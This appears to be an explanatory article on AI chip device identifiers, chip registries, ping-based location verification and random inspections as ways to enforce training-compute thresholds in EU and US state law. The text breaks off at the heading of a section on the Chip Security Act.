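# Unique device identifiers for AI training chips and the verification of training-run rules

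## AI chips, training compute and the rules that depend on them

A unique device identifier for an AI chip is a number, cryptographic key or physical trait that distinguishes that chip from every other. AI chips are data-centre processors built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Some researchers want every AI chip to carry an identifier that is hard to forge, and want governments to record who owns each chip, to help enforce laws that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A developer can break such a law by not reporting a training run, but a regulator with a list of chip owners would at least know which companies had enough chips to train such a model.

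### From chips to training compute

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, on data. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calculate the total from four quantities:

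Training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time moving data through memory and some calculations have to wait for others to finish. For language models it usually falls between 20% and 60%. The peak speed of an H100 is close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, the common format for training.

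Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips of that speed at 40% utilisation. Each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the run needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. About 7,900 chips could do the work in a year. A developer in more of a hurry needs more chips, in exact proportion:

| Length of run | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 4,800 | 48,000 |
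| 120 days | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| 365 days | 790 | 7,900 |

Erben and colleagues estimate that leading runs usually last two to four months and think it unlikely that any will ever last more than a year. The bottom row is therefore close to the smallest cluster that could complete the run under these assumptions. The year-long run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 15,900 chips at 20% utilisation, but only about 5,300 at 60%. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the peak speed and so halves the count. Chip designs differ in speed, so analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

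In July 2024 the AI company xAI brought its Memphis cluster to 100,000 H100s, the first installation of that size. At 40% utilisation it could pass 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on only 2,048 H800s, a related chip. At the same utilisation, a cluster of 2,048 H100s would need about 141 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

A second method calculates the same total from the model's size and training data. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, it processes. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained on 16,384 H100s, this rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues report that the chip-based and model-based estimates can differ by up to a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. They recommend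 the chip-based method to regulators, partly because developers treat a model's design and the size of its dataset as trade secrets. Outsiders can learn the number of chips more easily, and chip identifiers are meant to make this easier still.

### The thresholds now in law

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The lowest threshold discussed here, 10^25 FLOP, is in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has capabilities that match those of the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

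The provider must also tell the Commission about the model. The European Commission's *Article 52*, as it stood in July 2026, allows two weeks from when the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. This can happen before training starts. Because developers allocate computing power to a large run well in advance, the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on these duties, told providers to estimate the total before the main run begins and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notice must give the figure in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider arrived at it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use in case the total later exceeds it.

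Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

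The EU may change its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues equate that amount of compute with a training cost of only about $7 million. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a guidance page online in May 2026, lists the threshold as under review. Raising it would make chip records more useful, since an evader would have to hide ten times as many chips if the threshold were ten times higher.

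California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 operations and count later fine-tuning towards the total. California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. It must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. The law does not require developers to notify the state of the training run itself.

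New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It copies much of the Californian law but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also adds a form of registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people, but nothing about chips, data centres or planned training runs.

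An earlier American rule, Executive Order 14110, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden signed it in October 2023 and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It also required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, which is equivalent to 100,000 chips of H100 speed. The 7,900-chip cluster in the example above has about 8% of that capacity, so its owner could have spent a year on a run of 10^26 FLOP without having to report the cluster.

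### Self-reporting and the unnotified run

Under all these rules, the developer estimates its own compute, decides whether it has crossed the threshold and files the paperwork. An unnotified run is a training run that a developer should have reported to a regulator but did not. The term fits EU law best, because the AI Act requires a notice about the model, and developers are expected to file it before a large run begins. The nearest equivalent in California or New York is a developer that passes 10^26 operations and never publishes the required documents or, in New York, never files its disclosure statement.

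The Commission may designate an unreported model as one with systemic risk and may fine the provider for the missing notice, but it must first learn of the model. If the model is on public sale, Erben and colleagues think regulators could roughly estimate its training compute from its performance on standard tests. That clue is missing for a model that never leaves the company, which may still fall under the Act, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Andrš's example is a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which, by OpenAI's own account, one of its internal-only research models had the broadest confirmed role.

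Checking a figure that a developer has declared is much easier than finding a run that it has concealed. For declared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the chip-based estimate with the model-based one, and both with the electricity used. A mismatch of more than tenfold would be evidence that the developer had broken the rules. They concede that a careful fraud could pass this test, because the developer supplies all the numbers. For undeclared runs, they suggest using other people's records and physical traces. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers, regulators could map big clusters, chip vendors could disclose large sales, and employees could report violations. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, which makes most of these measures harder to carry out.

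*Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board (the Secretary-General's panel of independent scientists), similarly finds that self-reporting is no substitute for outside oversight. California's legislature seems to have had the same worry, since SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and aim for ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

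A chip registry, which links each device identifier to an owner and a place, would be one way to verify compliance with training-run rules. The EU's notification duty and the two state laws apply to developers and models, and do not create a registry. In 2025, the vendor disclosure that Erben and colleagues describe was an option for regulators to consider.

### Identifiers, registries, location checks and monitoring

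Discussions of chip tracking often confuse four tools that are used to answer different questions. A company that owned 8,000 H100s could perform just over 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation.

A device identifier lets an inspector who is physically examining an AI chip determine which individual chip it is. Many chips have an electronic chip ID (ECID), which the manufacturer writes permanently into the silicon. It usually records which wafer the chip came from and the chip's position on that wafer. The inspector cannot tell from the ID alone who owns the chip.

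The inspector needs the registry for that. If every seller has reported every sale, the inspector can look up the company and find 8,000 entries under its name. But the entries are accurate only as of the last report. If the owner ships half the chips abroad without reporting it, the record doesn't change.

Location verification addresses this problem by checking that a chip is where its owner says it is, either by visiting the site or by timing signals that travel to the chip and back. It is the central concern of the US Chip Security Act and is aimed mainly at diversion, the movement of a chip to an owner or place other than the approved one. An official who used all three tools could be confident that the company has 8,000 H100s in a particular building.

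The official would still not know what the chips were doing. They might be training a model, answering customers' questions with an old one or simulating the weather. To find out, someone has to monitor the computation, which is harder and more intrusive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and network monitors that owners could add to existing machines, but these measure only energy use and traffic between chips and cannot confirm what the computation is. Building the checks into the chips might reveal more. Expert estimates of what that would take between rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

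### Where the proposal came from

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, by the Harvard researcher Shavit (2023), turned the idea of policing training runs by tracking chips into a technical design with three parts. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. Developers would keep a record of every training run, detailed enough for an inspector to confirm that the run had produced those snapshots. Governments in chip-producing countries would also follow each chip through the supply chain. Inspectors would need this tracking because they would examine only a random sample of a company's chips, and the sample would prove little if the company could leave some chips off the list from which it was drawn.

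In February 2024, a larger group proposed chip tracking as a policy that could be adopted separately from monitoring. Their report, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had nineteen authors from universities, research institutes and OpenAI. According to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the report argues for regulating hardware because large-scale computing power can be detected, quantified and withheld, and because very few companies make the chips. The summary lists an international chip registry and workload monitoring as separate measures. The University of Cambridge's press release for the report, *Artificial intelligence*, adds the suggestion of a unique identifier on each chip to prevent smuggling. The authors called their ideas exploratory and warned that a registry could lead to a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

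## The case for registering every AI chip

Supporters of a chip registry argue that chips are easier to control than the other inputs to an AI model. People can copy datasets and algorithms and send them anywhere, but chips are physical objects, and each one can do only so many calculations per second. An article in the magazine Asterisk on regulating AI through its hardware quotes OpenAI researchers who observed in 2020 that manufacturers have to make chips from materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable".

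Very few companies make AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, mostly on a production process that probably only two or three plants can run. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines those plants need, and two or three firms dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Nuclear trade is much harder to watch. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group tries to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a registry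 that follows AI chips from fabrication to destruction as feasible in the near term. However, China is building its own supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips, and a registry without China would get no reports from Chinese factories.

A year-long training run of 10^26 FLOP requires about 7,900 H100s. With a complete list of chip owners, a regulator could rule out everyone who has far fewer and question the remaining companies. The list should be fairly short. Shavit points out that data-centre operators buy most AI chips because the chips are so expensive and need so much power and cooling. These companies can track their equipment and report what they sell.

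However, the company that trains a model often does not own the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that most AI development takes place on chips rented from cloud companies. A list of owners would therefore lead the regulator to a cloud company first. That company usually bills by the chip-hour, so it should know which customers rented enough chips for a large run.

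Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for large data centres, even though large data centres are hard to hide. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so an evader might not need a single large building, and inspectors may struggle to find small secret ones. According to Flaherty, in *Call to tag and track high end AI chips*, Diane Coyle, a co-author of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, said chip records would also help competition authorities keep the largest technology companies in check.

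### One chip's path to a data centre

Supporters want the records to begin in the factory because a chip that leaves unrecorded may never enter the registry. The path below combines Shavit's chain of custody with the reporting rules and production checks in later proposals.

TSMC makes each H100 as one of several dozen rectangles, called dies, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. In a registry, TSMC would record each wafer, the number of dies on it and the identifier of each die. To check these totals, inspectors could film the key machines around the clock, as Shavit suggests. They could also compare the factory's output with its purchases of materials, which might expose "ghost chips" that it had made but not declared.

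The wafer then goes to other plants, which test it, cut it up and package each working die with its memory. More companies do this work than run advanced factories, so Shavit wants secure and verifiable transport at every step. The packaging plant would confirm how many dies had arrived, list the failures and pass on the rest under the same identifiers. The list of failures needs checking too, since a dishonest plant could write off good dies and sell them. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip in a data centre as working until officials have certified its destruction, and the same rule would work for dies at the packaging plant.

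Next, a server maker installs the chip in a server, typically alongside seven others. The maker would record which chips went into which server, so that recording one server sale could update all eight chips' entries.

A distributor may then buy the server and resell it. The registry can't rely on the seller's word, because a distributor could report a sale to a respectable customer and ship the machines somewhere else. One proposal would address this by creating an international non-profit called OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip). The buyer would have to confirm every transfer within about a week, and ideally the seller would too. OHGOOD would verify both companies' identities and ask who ultimately controls them, so that nobody could buy chips anonymously through a shell company.

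When the server reaches a data centre, the operator confirms delivery and the registry lists the operator as the owner of all eight chips. The operator must then report any sale, loss or destruction. OHGOOD would also record who rents the chips, which would help a regulator find the developer using a cloud company's hardware.

If a chip disappears, its most recent holder is responsible. For example, if a distributor receives 1,000 servers containing 8,000 chips and its customer confirms the arrival of only 900 of the servers, the registry still lists the distributor as the holder of the other 800 chips. The distributor then has to produce them or explain what happened. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that this rule will give every company in the chain a strong reason to prevent diversion. The incentive is weaker once a customer has confirmed delivery,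 because responsibility then passes to the customer. If that customer is a shell company that vanishes with the chips, the regulator has nobody to fine, even though the registry shows which company was responsible. Identity checks are therefore as important as the record of transfers.

### Rival designs

The proposals share most of this path but differ on what the registry should contain and who should control it. Shavit proposed a "chip-owner directory" to support random inspections. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposed an international record of how many chips each company and country has. In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis developed a US version, with export controls as one of its main purposes. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the most demanding. It would stop the development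 of AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, and it relies on the registry to enforce limits on training.

| Proposal | Chips covered | Who runs it | Who may read it | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Data-centre AI chips, with an exemption for the few that individuals buy | A group of governments | Governments and inspectors that verify training rules | National civil and criminal penalties |
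| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | New, cutting-edge AI chips | Not named | Left open | Liability for diversion, with no amounts |
| Convergence Analysis | High-end AI chips | US Commerce Department | Not specified | Loss of access to American supply chains |
| OHGOOD | Chips that could do much of the training of a high-risk model | International non-profit | Everyone, by default | Fines, lost deposits, loss of access to chips |
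| Scher and colleagues | All chips in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Treaty body under the US and China | The treaty body and member states' inspectors | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

The work required to register AI chips depends most on which chips are covered. Some researchers have asked only for records of exports. In June 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* reported a call for exporters to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, when they ship advanced AI chips abroad. That would help against smuggling, but a company that bought its chips domestically would not appear in the records.

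Another option is to register large clusters. In October 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) asked BIS for a registry of American clusters above the threshold in President Biden's executive order, including every chip in them. The institute suspected that this threshold, 10^20 FLOP per second, was too high, because a cluster of that size could in theory complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 11 days. It suggested that 10^19 might be better. Even then, the 7,900-chip cluster that could finish such a run in a year would be just below that threshold. The BIS rule that the institute wanted to extend lost its basis when President Trump revoked the order three months later.

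Scher and colleagues set a far lower threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, or about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have fast connections between them or work together on a task. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register listing the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist. Countries would have to update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving any AI chips.

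The threshold is so low because the treaty's limits on training are much stricter than those in current law. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, training with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They would take 20 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 200 years to reach California's 10^26. A registry used only to enforce existing laws could leave out much bigger clusters, as long as owners could not secretly link many of them together.

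A low threshold is also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that officials could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also chose not to register "loose" chips outside any cluster. Governments would only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of these chips, in case somebody began to collect them. OHGOOD would similarly stop tracking a chip after its sale to a low-risk buyer, but would keep a reference such as the retailer's order number. If a company of concern later bought the chip, that company would have to register it again.

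Choosing who operates the registry partly means trading speed against coverage. Convergence Analysis favoured BIS because the American government would need the cooperation of only two or three companies to register new chips. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips on sale at the time. Most other designers kept their chips and sold cloud access to them, so a registry built on reports from Nvidia and AMD would miss a large amount of computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would fill this gap with a minimum registry that takes reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

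Resales abroad are harder for an American agency to track. Convergence Analysis found no precedent in US law for making two foreign companies report a transfer between themselves. It suggested a large expansion of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to some goods made in other countries with American technology. It expected allies to object, and warned that BIS could not enforce the policy without more funding. An international body would avoid accusations of American overreach, but governments would first have to agree to create one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes modelling it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, or on the satellite organisation Intelsat. Asterisk considered a government agency the most plausible operator but did not rule out an industry association or an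 independent watchdog.

For training-run rules, who can read the records matters just as much. The EU's AI Office could not use a registry at BIS unless the US government shared the data. OHGOOD avoids this problem by making the register public by default, which would also let outside researchers look for suspicious holdings. Its plan compares this with the IAEA's public list of nuclear reactors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is more cautious. It calls for working out, before anyone sets up a registry, how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse the information and whether small buyers could be left out to protect their privacy.

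The penalties mostly depend on the same few suppliers. Convergence Analysis would threaten to cut off companies that fail to report from American supply chains, including access to future chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would eventually withhold the best chips from countries that refused to join an international inspection system. Such threats work only while the buyer has no other source of good chips. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt a forbidden AI project directly. They acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

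OHGOOD adds a financial incentive. A chip's maker would pay a deposit of perhaps 5% of its price, and the registry would return the money in five yearly instalments to whoever owned the chip. For a $40,000 chip the deposit is $2,000, so a company with 8,000 of them would receive $3.2 million a year for keeping its records up to date. A smuggler might well accept losing $400 a year per chip, but the registry would see from the unclaimed payments which chips had gone missing and who had held them last.

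### How random checks keep the records honest

All these registries depend on reports from people who may have a reason to lie. An owner who secretly sells 1,000 chips can leave them on the register. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that, without routine and credible verification, such systems may become "symbolic rather than operational".

Inspectors don't have to see every chip to prevent this. They can pick identifiers at random from the register and ask the owner to produce those chips. According to Shavit, an inspector could visit the data centre and read the serial numbers there, or the owner could remove the storage drives and send the machines to a neutral site.

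This test needs individual identifiers. If the registry held only totals, a company with two data centres could show inspectors the same chips at both. With identifiers, the inspector asks for one specific chip and rejects any other, even one of the same model.

Suppose that m of an owner's C registered chips are missing. A random check picks a chip that is still there with probability 1 − m/C. The chance that s checks in a row all pick chips that are still there is (1 − m/C)^s, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

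Probability of detection = 1 − (1 − m/C)^s

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, each check has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. After 230 checks, the chance that none has found a problem is just under 10%, so the chance of detection is about 90%. Shavit assumes that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would take one person about three months. Raising the chance of detection to 99% would take about 460 checks.

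| Missing chips | Registered chips | Checks for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 2,300 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 230 |
| 7,900 | 100,000 | 28 |
| 7,900 | 10,000,000 | 2,900 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are missing, which helps a regulator worried about large training runs. If one company with 100,000 chips diverted enough of them for a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP, 28 checks would probably expose the diversion. The bottom row covers a regulator that has no particular suspect and has to sample from 10 million chips around the world. Several owners could try to avoid detection by each giving up a small part of their stock, so that no single audit was likely to find anything. Sampling from all their chips together would address this but require more checks.

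The formula assumes that every check is an independent draw from the whole register, so the same chip could come up twice. Inspectors who never repeat a chip would need very slightly fewer checks. More importantly, the formula also assumes that the draw is random and that the owner has no time to prepare for it. An owner with a few weeks' warning might be able to bring the missing chips back.

The US Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, leaves open whether inspections must be a surprise. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows for "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several possible security measures. The word "periodic" allows surprise visits but does not require them. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections have to be random or come at very short notice.

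The formula also assumes that inspectors can tell whether they are looking at the right chip, which depends on how hard the identifier is to forge. It further assumes that a missing chip always indicates wrongdoing, but real records contain mistakes. If 0.1% of an honest owner's entries had clerical errors, 230 checks would have about a one-in-five chance of finding a discrepancy. The regulator would then have to investigate before accusing anyone. Certificates of destruction and advance notice of transfers would help, because an owner could not easily claim afterwards that a missing chip had been scrapped or was in transit.

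Above all, the formula applies only to registered chips. A company might have 100,000 registered chips, all in their proper places, and another 8,000 that never entered the registry. Inspectors could check all 100,000 and find nothing wrong while the other 8,000 completed a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year. The unregistered chips might be older than the registry or come from a factory that does not report to it.

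Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips and that governments might never locate some of them, but he expected these chips to matter less as newer ones became faster. Scher and colleagues do not want to wait for that, because they argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. They want governments to search for existing clusters using sales records, electricity consumption, interviews with the technicians who build data centres, and intelligence agencies.

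## The case for chips that confirm their location

A registry entry goes out of date when somebody moves or sells a chip without reporting it, and inspectors checking a random sample may take months to notice. Supporters of location verification want the chip itself to help confirm where it is. The idea comes from export control. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the rules by buying chips elsewhere and shipping them into China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that every sale between a chip's designer and its final user gives smugglers an opportunity.

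In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, and that the supply chain had "sources of leakages".

American officials already check some exports after delivery, but not reliably. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general criticised how BIS handled these checks for sensitive goods sent to China and Hong Kong (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). BIS managers had not made sure that staff carried out the outstanding checks in the inspector general's sample. They also had not consistently reviewed finished checks on time or used them effectively against possible violators.

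The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended combining notices of exports and ownership transfers with location checks. Chip designers would add software that let an owner prove a chip was not in China. BIS would then have a recent report of who owned each chip, and some evidence of its location that did not depend on the owner's word.

### How a ping limits a chip's distance

The leading method, ping-based location verification, measures how long a signal takes to travel to a chip and back. It relies on trusted servers at known positions, which engineers call landmarks. A check has five steps:

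1. The server generates a long random number, sends it to the chip and records the time.
2. The chip uses a secret key to sign the number. Only a device that holds the key can produce a valid signature.
3. The chip sends the signature back.
4. The server records the time of arrival and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.
5. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

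The random number prevents the owner from preparing a reply in advance and sending it early. The signature prevents a computer closer to the server from answering in the chip's place. This protection fails if somebody has extracted the key. Tee and Happel think an adversary with physical access to the chip could do this (*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*).

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and they have to go both ways:

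Maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signals have travelled at most 2,000 km in total, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. Suppose a chip is 500 km away, the cable route is 750 km long, and the equipment and signing add 2 ms. The reply would take 9.5 ms, and the server could conclude only that the chip was within 950 km.

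A dishonest owner can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't make a signal travel faster than the network allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean the network was busy. The server can ping the chip many times and use the fastest reply. It can also compare results from other servers, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

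The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published an early study of the method, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, in 2024. The study uses Japan and China as its example. The nearest part of China is roughly 1,100 km from Tokyo, so a 10 ms reply to a server in Tokyo would rule out China, although the chip might be in South Korea. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within 1.4 ms, including the time to sign.

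These distances assume that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals in air travel at about 300 km per ms, so a smuggler with a private radio link could reply from farther away. A regulator guarding against this would have to allow 1,500 km for a 10 ms reply, and a circle of that radius around Tokyo includes a corner of north-eastern China.

The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the method, claims it is accurate to about 50 miles (80 km). A signal in optical fibre travels that distance and back in 0.8 ms, so guaranteeing that accuracy would require a server very close to the chip. With more distant servers, analysts would have to estimate the chip's position from typical network delays, and an owner who delayed some replies could distort the estimate. GPS is more precise, but IAPS preferred timing because timing is harder to falsify.

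### The site, the owner and the workload

Export control officials mainly want to know whether a chip has reached China, so it is often enough for them to know which country it is in, but a regulator of training runs needs to know more than that.

Round-trip times to two data centres 5 km apart differ by only 0.05 ms, which ordinary variations in network traffic would hide. An owner could therefore move 8,000 chips from a registered data centre to a warehouse across town and still pass every ping test, and inspectors who wanted to examine the chips would go to the wrong building.

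A ping also can't reveal a change of owner. The chip keeps its signing key when one company sells it to another, so its replies look the same. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a criticism of the proposed US law, gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server that might provide cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with links to China.

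The reply also contains no information about what the chip is computing. The CAIS Action Fund treats this as an advantage, since companies would not have to expose their customers' computations, but it is a serious gap for verifying compliance with a training-run rule.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) distinguishes three things officials might want to check: that a chip stays in an authorised place, that its user is legitimate, and that nobody is using it for a prohibited purpose. Pings help with the first. A regulator looking for an unreported training run needs the second to identify the developer and the third to establish that a training run took place.

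### CSET's comparison of the methods

Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the alternatives in a 2026 study, *Tracking AI Chips*. They grouped the methods into five families:

- physical inspections;
- mail-in inspections;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, using GPS, pings or the networks to which a chip connects.

They then judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria, Feldgoise told Tavenner. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. The study recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which for now would limit them to inspections and pings.

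The researchers compared pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. In every scenario, pings were expected to detect at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

Each inspection costs money because inspectors have to travel, whereas a server can send another ping for almost nothing. Pings can therefore replace sampling for some purposes. An inspector might need three months of random checks to discover that 1,000 of an owner's 100,000 chips are missing, but a server could ping all 100,000 every day. Chips moved to another continent would reply too slowly or not at all, but an inspector would still be more likely to notice that chips had been moved across town.

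BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a trick in which a company passes an audit by showing inspectors replica servers that don't work. Pings also help against this, because a replica cannot sign a challenge. Inspectors could catch it without pings by switching on the machines and reading the chips' identifiers, but not by quickly counting the servers.

The CSET researchers admit that pings have "serious limitations", and they want inspections to supplement them, particularly to follow up suspicious results. CSET's *export controls* page, which summarises the cost analysis, also favours a ping system with a few inspections. This combination is reasonable because a failed ping gives officials a reason to visit, and a visit can settle whether the chip is missing, broken or just offline.

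The simulations are also more useful for ranking the two methods than for predicting how many smuggled chips either would catch. Feldgoise says nobody knows how much smuggling has escaped detection, and that it matters a great deal whether the hidden share is 50% or 90%. If investigators knew of 10,000 diverted chips, the true total would be 20,000 at 50% and 100,000 at 90%. He also calls the deterrent effect "unknowable". Location checks would raise smugglers' costs, but some might still profit.

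### The cost and Nvidia's software

IAPS estimated that setting up a ping system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million, which is the price of 25 chips at $40,000 each. Governments would still need staff to investigate failed pings, because the system would achieve little if nobody followed them up. The inspector general's findings suggest that BIS might struggle to do this.

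Chip companies would probably not have to redesign their products. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) argues that a firmware update, a change to the chip's built-in software, would be enough. Modern AI chips already have a feature called attestation that lets a chip send a signed statement of its identity and the software it runs. Cloud companies use it to show customers that nobody has tampered with their machines. A ping system would add a timer to this exchange. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) notes that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

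Nvidia has been developing similar software itself. The technology site Parameter reported on a location-verification feature for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H100. In October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked the company about possible uses of its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

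Software that helps an honest operator track its chips may not be suitable for a regulator, because a smuggler would leave optional software switched off. To rely on Fleet Intelligence or a similar tool, a regulator would need to know that the chip signs each reply, that someone other than the owner runs the timing servers, and that officials find out when the replies stop.

Nvidia has not publicly confirmed that it could meet a legal requirement for location checks. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the proposed law, told MIT Technology Review that he had raised technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives in private. Their reaction, he said, was "yeah, of course we can do this", although they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

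### The Chip Security Act

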